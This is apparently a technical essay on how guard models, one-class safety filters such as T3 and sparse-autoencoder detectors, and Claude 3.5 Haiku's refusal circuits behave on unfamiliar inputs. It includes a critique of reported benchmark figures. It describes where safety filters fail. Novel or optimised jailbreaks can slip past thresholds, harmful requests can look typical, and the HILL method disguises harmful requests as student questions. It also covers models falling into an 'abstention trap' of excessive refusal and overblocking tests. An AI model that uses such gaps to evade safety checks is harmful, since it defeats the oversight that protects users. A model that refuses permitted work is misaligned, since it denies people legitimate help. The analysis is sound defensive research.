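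One clear exception to this pattern is a set of adversarial digits, which Kang and colleagues made by altering each image in the direction that most increased the network's error. These digits produced larger activations than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution, probably because the alterations align the activations with the weights. Jailbreaks optimised against a filter may have the same effect, which would make reversion least dependable against the inputs that most worry developers.

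The other exception came from a network that estimated people's ages. Blurred faces moved its predictions towards the OCS, but speckled faces moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Other research has found networks whose outputs grow without limit far from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the difference to network design, since probabilities cannot exceed 1 and normalisation layers bound activations. It also argues that a constant output is in some respects more dangerous than one that grows without limit, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling number.

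In language models, the constant may come from a few very large activations as well as from ordinary bias terms. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that these activations can be 100,000 times larger than the others, stay nearly the same whatever the input, and act as bias terms. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that their size and direction are also stable across tasks in the newer Qwen3-4B. These activations could carry a default answer, but their stability is not evidence that the model gives a constant verdict.

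### A guard model's constant

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer trains a guard model with cross-entropy loss on data of which 10% is harmful. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is then a harm probability of 0.10, or a log-odds of ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. With balanced data, it is 0.50, or a log-odds of 0. If the guard reverts completely to the OCS on novel inputs, it gives them all the same score, so it flags either all of them or none, depending on the threshold.

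| Harmful share of training data | Constant score | Log-odds | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.20 | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| 33% | 0.33 | −0.69 | Flags | Passes | Passes |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Flags | Flags | Passes |

Reversion is usually partial, so the input still has some effect. Suppose that in the guard trained on 10% harmful data, the features of a familiar attack add 5 to the log-odds and those of a familiar harmless message subtract 3, giving harm probabilities of 0.94 and 0.01. If unfamiliarity cuts both effects to a tenth, a novel attack gets 0.15 and a novel harmless message gets 0.08. A threshold of 0.05 would flag both novel messages but pass familiar harmless ones. No threshold can do this for Detector A, because it scores all novel inputs like familiar harmless ones.

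Small differences in the training mix can matter when the threshold is near the constant. For the original Llama Guard, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, labelled 13,997 prompts and the same number of responses. About 48% of the prompts and 53% of the responses were unsafe. With full reversion and a threshold of 0.5, the guard would let every unfamiliar prompt through and flag every unfamiliar response. (The real constants would be lower, because in training they also removed the relevant rules from the guard's instructions for some unsafe examples and relabelled those examples as safe.)

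The constant depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples used to compute the training loss, counting any repeats. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard trained on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 harmless prompts, with the harmful ones repeated until the two sides were equal. This repetition raises the constant from 0.25 to 0.50.

Some evidence suggests that real classifiers respond to the mix of classes in their training data. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the number of safe examples in a balanced training set led a guard to change its verdict on some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The OCS would also shift toward safe, from 0.50 to 0.33, although borderline items are not necessarily unfamiliar. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues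 (2024) trained image classifiers on a dataset whose largest class had 100 times as many pictures as its smallest. When these classifiers mistook an unknown object for a known one, they tended to choose one of the large classes.

Other results fit the calculation badly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* also covers a guard whose only harmless training examples came from requests containing a harm-related word, so ordinary chat messages were new to it. The training data again had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which made the OCS 0.50, but the guard scored 7% to 11% of ordinary messages close to 1. Keeping false alarms down required a threshold of 0.9995, at which the guard's recall was only 0.40. Including ordinary harmless text in training largely fixed the problem.

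Giving a guard a blank prompt is a crude way to see its default. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave several guards a single space as the user's message. The implied probability of harm was 0.5% for WildGuard, 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 24.5% for the original Llama Guard and 70.6% for the stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis guard. So defaults differ greatly between guards, and the stricter Aegis would flag a blank message at a threshold of 0.5. But a blank message is an odd stand-in for an unfamiliar one, since "safe" is clearly the correct answer to it.

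A more basic doubt is that "safe" may be a catch-all class, and none of the datasets that Kang and colleagues used had one. In those datasets, the network could learn features for each class or value. If a guard learns features only for harm, its constant also has to give the right answer for ordinary safe messages, so it will be lower than the share of harmful examples. The guard would then behave like detector A, and developers could infer little about its score on novel inputs from the label mix.

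### Choosing the default through rewards

If developers know which answer a network will fall back to on unfamiliar inputs, they can make that answer a cautious one. Kang and colleagues tested this by letting a network either classify an image or abstain. It received a reward of +1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining.

They trained one network to predict the reward of each choice and then take the choice with the highest prediction. With the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, any given class is correct a tenth of the time, so its average reward is

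0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The OCS is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became noisier, the predictions approached these values and the network abstained more often.

An ordinary classifier, trained to name the correct class, almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images were. Abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data, so its OCS gives abstaining no weight. The two networks earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor increasingly outperformed the classifier as the images became less familiar. The same happened on three other image datasets.

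With these rewards, abstaining is better whenever the chance of being right is below 0.8. A developer could apply that rule to an ordinary classifier's probabilities, provided they were accurate. Kang and colleagues built such a system as an upper bound, but they had to adjust its probabilities using the shifted test images, which a developer would not have in advance. They use reward prediction to show that the training objective sets the default, and don't present it as the best way to abstain.

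A filter could use the same method. Suppose that allowing a harmless message earns +1, allowing a harmful one earns −L, and blocking earns 0. If 10% of the training messages are harmful, allowing earns 0.9 − 0.1L on average. This is negative when L exceeds 9, meaning that the developers consider a missed attack more than nine times as bad as answering a harmless message is good. A filter that predicts rewards would then drift towards blocking unfamiliar messages, including harmless ones. The rewards let developers choose between the errors of detector A and those of detector B, but they do not give the filter a concept of harm.

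### The labels on unfamiliar examples

A language model has already learned from vast amounts of text before developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that its default comes from only some of those examples, the ones that require knowledge the model lacks. When the model already knows the subject, it can learn to connect the question to its answer. When it does not, the easiest way to reduce the loss is a blind guess that suits all the unfamiliar examples at once:

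P_unf = argmin_P Σ_(i unfamiliar) L(P, s_i)

Here s_i is the target answer or the reward for example *i*. The calculation is the same as for the OCS, but it uses only the unfamiliar examples.

One test of this idea used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model, before fine-tuning, gave the correct option a probability below about 0.70. One copy of the model was fine-tuned on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second copy was fine-tuned on a set where the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C, even when the correct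 answer was A or D.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on trivia questions from TriviaQA, counting a question as unfamiliar if the model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. When all the training targets were correct answers, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", it increasingly said that instead. As a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets to randomly chosen questions. That model also said "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Both training sets had the same proportion of "I don't know" targets, so that proportion cannot explain the difference.

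Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, gave a similar result. The model earned +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. Guessing was therefore better than abstaining when abstaining earned −3, but worse when it earned 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed in the first case and increasingly abstained in the second.

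Such a default can become too common. *TruthRL* (2025) uses rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model's sampled responses to a question are all either wrong or uncertain, training pushes it towards expressing uncertainty. *KARL* (2026) found that such questions predominate early in training with fixed rewards, and that models can fall into an "abstention trap" that stops their accuracy from improving. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

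In the experiment closest to a safety classifier, Kang and colleagues trained models to label answers as correct or incorrect. The familiar training examples were split evenly between the two labels. When the unfamiliar training examples were all correct or all incorrect, the models' judgements of unfamiliar test answers drifted towards that label, whether or not it was right.

They used this to train models to write biographies. One judge learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which included true facts that Llama 2 had not learned, and it rated unfamiliar claims too highly. Another learned from Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it rated them low by default. Training with the first judge produced biographies in which 53% of the claims were true, and the second raised this to 64%. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 54% and 80%.

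If guard models behave the same way, the earlier calculation should use only the training examples that are unfamiliar to the base model. Imagine 1,000 training examples, of which 100 are harmful. Sixty of the 1,000 are unfamiliar to the base model, and 45 of those are harmful, perhaps because they are jailbreaks in obscure codes. The OCS is 0.10 for the whole set but 0.75 for the unfamiliar examples. At a threshold of 0.5, a guard that falls back to 0.10 will let novel inputs through, while one that falls back to 0.75 will flag them.

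### From not knowing to refusing

Newer models show a similar effect. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed from the training answers any claim that the base model could not recall consistently. When too little remained, they substituted a refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 3 4B declined to write 4 of 500 biographies. After fine-tuning on the edited answers, it declined 252, and the ordinary version had made things up about almost all of those people. The share of supported claims in the remaining biographies rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell by about half.

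However, training a model to refuse works better for some kinds of error than for others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated false answers about subjects the model barely knows from false answers that come from a strong association, such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace. They trained models to refuse one kind or the other while still answering the questions they got right. The models refused 82% of the time for barely known subjects but only 33% of the time for misleading associations. The internal activations for the misleading associations largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Activations for barely known subjects were weaker, as the fading-signal explanation predicts, but only by about 5% in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

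None of these fine-tuning experiments used a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also used models of 1.5 to 8 billion. A much larger model knows more, so fewer of its training examples would be unfamiliar, and those few would determine its default answer.

Refusing a harmful request also differs from admitting ignorance. Kang and colleagues studied questions that resemble the fine-tuning data in style but ask about something the base model doesn't know, and they excluded questions unlike the fine-tuning data. A new jailbreak is often unlike the fine-tuning data. The model may understand both the chemistry and the code that hides the request, even though its safety training included nothing similar. In that case the blind-guess argument gives no reason to expect either a refusal or an answer. It applies better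 to a request in a language the model barely understands, where it predicts whichever response, refusing or trying to help, was more common among the barely understood examples in fine-tuning. Showing that models have default refusal circuits would require evidence from their internals.

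## Trust The Typical: a filter trained only on safe text

Developers can choose a filter's default by training it on only one class. A filter trained only on safe text learns what such text looks like and flags everything else, so "harmful" is its residual default, as in detector B. Safe examples are easy to collect, and developers don't have to predict new attacks.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built T3, a filter trained only on safe text. They argue that listing harms favours the attacker, who only has to find an attack that isn't on the list. In several of their tests, T3 beat guard models trained on harmful examples. But T3 measures how unusual a text is, and unusual texts are often harmless.

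### Learning a region from one class

The best-known one-class method is the *one-class support vector machine*. It separates the training examples from the origin, the point where every feature is zero. As Perera and Patel (2021) explain in *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition*, the origin serves as a stand-in for the missing second class. Training minimises

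½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to w·φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example *i*. Here φ(x_i) is the list of features for example *i*, w is a list of weights, and ρ is the score an example needs in order to count as normal. ξ_i is the amount by which example *i* falls short of that score, and n is the number of examples. The developer sets ν, which caps the share of training examples left outside the region.

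In the usual version, w·φ(x) is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to certain training examples. An input unlike all of them scores close to zero, which is below ρ, so the machine rejects it.

*Support vector data description* (SVDD) instead finds a small sphere that encloses most of the training examples. It minimises r² + C Σ_i ξ_i subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ r² + ξ_i, where a is the centre, r is the radius and C sets the penalty for leaving an example outside.

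In *Deep SVDD*, a neural network learns the features. Training adjusts the network φ to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i) − a‖²

which is the average squared distance between the normal examples and a fixed centre. The same distance, measured for a new input, is its anomaly score. One danger is that a network that sends every input to the centre has a loss of zero and detects nothing.

These methods keep the "normal" region small, which limits its open space risk, but their objectives contain no information about what to reject. Perera and Patel trained a network to compress images of the digit 1 into two numbers, then drew an SVDD boundary around the results. Many images of other digits also fell inside the boundary. They expect more than two numbers would reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

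### Adding known anomalies

Developers often have some examples of what they want to reject. *Outlier exposure* means adding such examples to the training data, much as Dhamija and colleagues added letters when training a network on digits.

A classifier may learn to reject only the kinds of anomaly it has seen. It may draw a single boundary between those anomalies and the normal class, then accept anything else on the normal side, as the dog classifier accepted a raccoon. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar failure on artificial data, where an ordinary classifier generalised badly but a network that enclosed the normal class in a sphere learned a compact region.

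They got a very different result with photographs. They treated one class of pictures as normal and tested whether a detector could reject the others. The known anomalies, or outliers, used in training came from none of the classes in the test. On 30 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier needed only 64 random outlier images to beat the best earlier method, which had an AUROC of 85.7 out of 100. With the full set of outliers, the classifier reached 97.7 and the sphere-based network reached 97.3. On CIFAR-10, Deep SVDD scored 64.8 without outliers, while a classifier with outliers scored 96.1.

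Ruff and colleagues think a few outlier photographs help so much because each contains detail at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. When they blurred the outliers, performance fell quickly, and with enough blur the sphere-based network did better than the classifier. It also did better on handwritten digits, which have less fine detail.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports competitive results with a single well-chosen outlier, but weaker results with only a few outliers when the normal class contained several distinct kinds of image or the anomalies were subtle. A safety filter is likely to face both problems, since safe text covers almost every subject and a harmful request may differ from a harmless one by a few words.

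Outlier exposure can also fail on larger problems. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared it with ordinary training, using the maximum-logit score for both. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets from 94.4 to 98.6 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. For a network trained on bird species, it lowered the AUROC on the easier set of new species from 88.3 to 79.2 with one source of outliers and to 75.2 with another. But with the first source, it slightly improved detection of new ImageNet classes.

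Wang and colleagues attribute the success on small benchmarks largely to overlap between the training and test outliers. For larger datasets, they found it hard to collect outliers that represent everything a network might encounter. Developers who collect examples of attacks have the same difficulty, which T3 avoids by training without harmful examples.

### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 compares each new prompt with about 40,000 safe ones. According to the paper's main text, these come in equal parts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions and answers. An appendix also lists Anthropic's HH-RLHF, even though Ganguly and colleagues say elsewhere that its "safe" examples include lists of profanities.

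Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each convert a prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. T3 scales every embedding to the same length, so only its direction matters.

For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's *k* nearest neighbours in the reference set. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested. It then computes four measures:

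| Measure | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls containing the prompt, divided by *k* times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the new prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

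(This "recall" is unrelated to the share of harmful items that a filter catches.)

With three encoders, each prompt gets twelve numbers. A density model learns which combinations are common among safe prompts, and T3 gives unlikely combinations a high anomaly score. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions. The other uses a one-class support vector machine.

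Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test. Prompts that resemble each other have close neighbours, so the balls around them are small and may contain no reference prompts. A batch of very similar prompts would therefore tend to look unusual even if all were harmless.

Recall and coverage contribute much of T3's accuracy. On four datasets, these two measures alone gave AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for precision and density alone. An operator who scored prompts one at a time, or in small mixed batches, might not get the same results.

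### Strong and weak results

The table shows the AUROC for both versions of T3 and for DuoGuard, a conventional guard model.

| Test set | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.827 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.895 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.824 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
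| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.853 |
| XSTest (queries that test overblocking) | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.842 |

T3 was far ahead on offensive posts and hate speech, but far behind on BeaverTails and XSTest. The support vector machine's 0.58 on XSTest is not much better than guessing.

Ganguly and colleagues also report false positive rates at 95% recall. On OffensEval, the rate was 2.0% for T3 and 75.2% for DuoGuard. They describe this as a 37-fold reduction relative to the best baseline, but the Perspective filter did better than DuoGuard on the same test, with a rate of 51.7%. On another dataset, Civil Comments, Perspective's rate of 14.1% was lower than T3's 17.2%.

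The reported percentages may not measure false alarms. Ganguly and colleagues define the figure as the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. One of their tests used 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, and reported a rate of 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts, since 10 would be 4.0% and 11 would be 4.4%. Another test used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Its rate of 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

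So the figure is probably the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it lets 95% of safe ones through. If so, the OffensEval result means T3 catches 98% of offensive posts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. That is still very good, but the reductions in false alarms that the paper claims would actually be reductions in missed attacks. The AUROCs are the same under either reading.

### The missing harmless texts

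The choice of safe texts is a more serious problem. Each benchmark supplied only the harmful examples, and the safe ones came from a held-out part of T3's own corpus. OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe corpus is mostly instructions to a chatbot. A detector that flagged anything written like a social media post could get an AUROC close to 1 without responding to offensiveness.

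T3's AUROC was above 0.99 for harmful prompts about code and about human resources. But the safe prompts again came from the general corpus, so the tests did not measure how often T3 flags ordinary questions about debugging or parental leave.

In the multilingual test, T3 with the support vector machine scored between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages. The safe prompts came from OpenAssistant, and Ganguly and colleagues say the detector was trained only on English. If the safe test prompts were also in English, a detector that flagged everything not in English would have scored perfectly in 13 of the 14 languages.

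T3 also scored 0.980 on the English prompts, so it must have used something besides language. However, showing that it ignores language would require harmless prompts in the other 13. (On the MOOD benchmark for monitors, another distance-based detector flagged harmless text in Swahili.)

All these tests compare novel harmful inputs with familiar harmless ones, a comparison on which detector B also gets a perfect AUROC.

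In a few tests, the "harmful" examples included texts that were actually harmless. For the WildGuardMix dataset, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or written in an adversarial style, so T3 got credit for flagging harmless questions written like jailbreaks. In another test, mathematics problems were the safe class, and the texts to reject were harmless ones about philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly all the methods did very well on that test.

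### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Let p_s(x) be how common a text *x* is among safe prompts, p_h(x) how common it is among harmful ones, and π the share of all prompts that are harmful. The probability that *x* is harmful is

π p_h(x) ÷ [π p_h(x) + (1 − π) p_s(x)]

T3's training provides information only about p_s. Suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful and that two unusual texts both have p_s = 0.0001. If p_h is 0.01 for the first and 0.000001 for the second, the first has about a 50% chance of being harmful and the second about a 0.01% chance. A detector that depends only on p_s gives both the same score, even if its estimate of p_s is perfect.

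Ganguly and colleagues prove that their measures can detect several kinds of difference between safe prompts and a new set of prompts. For example, if a share α of the new prompts lies outside the region that safe prompts occupy, the average precision approaches 1 − α as the reference set grows. The proof doesn't require the new prompts to be harmful, so the same result would hold for harmless questions on unfamiliar subjects.

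Trust The Typical nevertheless concludes from T3's consistency across subjects and languages that harmful content has a "geometric signature", a recognisable position relative to ordinary text. Some of the paper's other results point against this. It also tested the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a prompt lies from the average safe prompt, adjusted for how much safe prompts vary in each direction. This measure had an AUROC of only 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful instructions, which means that a random harmful instruction looked more typical than a random safe prompt 78% of the time. The scores were similarly low on XSTest (0.23) and BeaverTails (0.25), but between 0.62 and 0.73 on the six toxicity datasets.

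Harmful requests in short, ordinary English may be closer to the middle of the safe corpus than many safe prompts are. For example, "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" is more ordinary English than a recipe in an unfamiliar dialect. This contradicts Ganguly and colleagues' argument that attacks must, by definition, depart from natural language. Their argument is more plausible for jailbreaks that use strange codes or strings of symbols.

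T3's performance also depended on the encoder. With encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, its support vector machine version scored 0.891 and 0.901 on OffensEval, down from 0.994. If harm had a clear signature in the meaning of a text, we would expect stronger encoders to preserve it. Ganguly and colleagues note that T3 still beat the other distance-based methods, but they do not explain the drop.

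### The case for T3

The best evidence for T3 comes from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that language models sometimes refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse. Both classes come from the same benchmark, so T3 could not separate them just by recognising text that resembles its training corpus. T3's AUROC was 0.911 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.934 with the support vector machine, close to DuoGuard's 0.931. Its distances therefore appear to contain some information about harm, or about something closely associated with harm in this collection.

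For this test, however, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts, so it had already seen many borderline harmless questions like those it had to let through. The result does not show how the general version, trained on ordinary instructions, would treat such questions. It suggests that a one-class filter needs harmless examples close to the boundary, just as the digit network learned more from letters than from photographs.

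Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3's AUROC was still about 0.98, which they suggest is because the questions express harmful intent in unusual ways.

That test had only 46 attacks, and its 250 safe prompts came from Dolly. It included no harmless questions that began like the attacks, for example with "I am studying chemistry". T3's recall measure may also have influenced the result. For safe prompts, its expected value is k/n, where n is the number of prompts tested together. If the researchers scored the two groups separately, the expected value would have been k/46 for the attacks and k/250 for the safe prompts, even if both groups were equally typical.

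T3 failed on HH-RLHF, where the task was to distinguish the answers that people had preferred from those they had rejected. Every method tested performed close to chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because the preferred answers also contain toxic text and the two answers in a pair may differ by a single word. People can also reject an answer for being unhelpful, so the failure is weak evidence about harm in general. But it does show that T3's distances could not usefully separate two classes that shared a source, a format and most of their wording.

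Trust The Typical defends its method more broadly by arguing that every safety method depends on its training data, that guard models also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that a collection of safe prompts is easier to maintain than a complete list of attacks. The paper proposes using T3 to screen for unusual texts and a model that reasons about intent for the borderline cases. This division of labour seems sensible, provided the second model also checks the unusual texts that T3 flags.

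### A detector tested on new harmless subjects

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test that is missing for T3. Its one-class detector reads a language model's activations at the last token of the response, rather than a prompt's embedding.

There are thousands of these activations, and distances often become uninformative in so many dimensions. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that converts the activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. For some of their models, it turns 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Similar texts mostly activate the same features, a property the researchers call *local sparsity*, so only a small part of the list matters for any group of similar texts.

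The simpler of their two main detectors first sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters. It then keeps only the features that are most often active in safe text, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. For a new response, it finds the nearest cluster and computes

s(x) = Σ_j m_j |z_j(x) − μ_j|

where z_j(x) is the value of feature *j*, μ_j is its average in that cluster, and m_j is 1 for the features it keeps and 0 for the rest. A high score means that the response is unusual even for its nearest cluster.

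The safe data included the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks and harmless examples from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, which also supplied some of the unsafe examples. The source of a text was therefore a less reliable clue to whether it was safe than in most of T3's tests. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was between 0.856 and 0.937. The one-class support vector machine scored between 0.829 and 0.886, and Deep SVDD between 0.389 and 0.665.

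A linear probe trained on both safe and unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught at least 90% of the unsafe examples, whereas the one-class detector caught between 26% and 68%. Training without harmful examples therefore leads a detector to miss many more unsafe examples, at least when the unsafe test examples resemble those available for training.

Chen and colleagues then tested the detector on two kinds of harmless text that were absent from its training data. These were HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of familiar safe examples. The table shows how much of the new harmless text the detector flagged before and after they corrected it with a small labelled sample.

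| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% |

Before correction, the detector flagged more than half of the new harmless text on four of the six models. When Chen and colleagues included this text among the safe examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three models, which means the detector tended to rate unsafe examples as more typical than safe ones. A filter that treats text as harmful by default would behave this way.

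The correction used labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, or roughly 3,100 and 540 texts. Within each cluster *c*, Chen and colleagues converted the score into a probability of harm:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_c s(x) + b_c))

The numbers a_c and b_c differ between clusters, so the same distance can indicate harm in one cluster and a harmless new subject in another. In some clusters, unsafe examples were closer to the centre than safe ones, and a negative a_c reverses the ranking there.

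The correction worked because the unsafe text and the new harmless text, both unfamiliar to the filter, were concentrated in different clusters. Depending on the model, 2 to 9 clusters contained half of the unsafe examples, and 1 to 3 contained half of the new harmless ones. These two sets of clusters did not overlap on any of the six models. The correction raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, similar to the supervised probe's 0.953 to 0.981 on the same mixture.

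So the activations do contain information that separates harm from novelty, but the detector could use it only after getting labelled harmful and harmless examples. The corrected version is therefore no longer a one-class method. Its labelled harmless examples also came from the same two collections as the test examples, so those subjects were no longer entirely new to it. How it would treat a third unfamiliar subject is unknown.

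Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how closely a detector trained on a finite sample matches an ideal one built from complete knowledge of safe text. But they note that even the ideal detector may fail to separate safe text from unsafe text, because that also depends on the unsafe text. They also warn that operators may respond to false alarms by loosening the threshold, which lets more harmful text through, and advise against using such detectors on their own in place of supervised ones.

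## Refusal inside language models

A chatbot's own refusals may also follow a default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced two kinds of refusal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku declines factual questions by default, and features for familiar people and topics switch this refusal off. For harmful requests, features for particular harms switch refusal on instead.

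### Two circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a *replacement model* that imitates much of Haiku's computation with 30 million features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or state capitals. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features raise or lower one another and, eventually, the probability of the next word. The graph describes the replacement model and may be wrong about Haiku, so they checked it by changing the strength of some features inside Haiku and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

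When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku apologised that it could find no record of him. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which get input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen the "can't answer" features and get input from a general feature for first names, so Haiku seems to treat every name as unfamiliar at first. A question about Michael Jordan activates features related to him, which activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

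Most of the interventions had the expected effects. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them for Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

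This circuit resembles detector B, with "can't answer" in place of "harmful". Haiku has presence features for what is familiar, and it refuses questions that activate none of them. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions paired with "I don't know" could produce such a default. The presence features can also respond to the wrong thing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and Haiku declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough.

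Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Neither substance indicates harm on its own, so the refusal depends on the combination.

To see what such refusals have in common, Lindsey and colleagues computed graphs for 200 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a varied collection of harmful requests. Several dozen features consistently influenced the refusals and were strongly connected to one another. Some respond to one danger, such as backdoors in hacking, and are mostly active in the kind of text that models read in pretraining. These feed more general features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. Features learned from pretraining text alone included very few for refusal.

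Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected these to general "harmful request" features, which trigger the refusal. If so, this circuit, like detectors A and C, lets a request through unless a harm feature responds. The harms that can trigger a refusal should also be much more varied than the fine-tuning examples, because pretraining text describes so many. But Haiku could still answer a request involving a harm that fine-tuning failed to connect to these features. The graphs cannot show how often this happens, because they explain only refusals that occurred.

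The method gave its developers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The graphs also don't show what determines which earlier words the model draws information from. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The two circuits were found in one small model from 2024, and nobody has shown how many of its refusals they account for.

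### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Comparing averages is a cruder way to look inside a model, but it works on thousands of prompts at once. Researchers record the activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation, harmful prompts) − (mean activation, harmless prompts)

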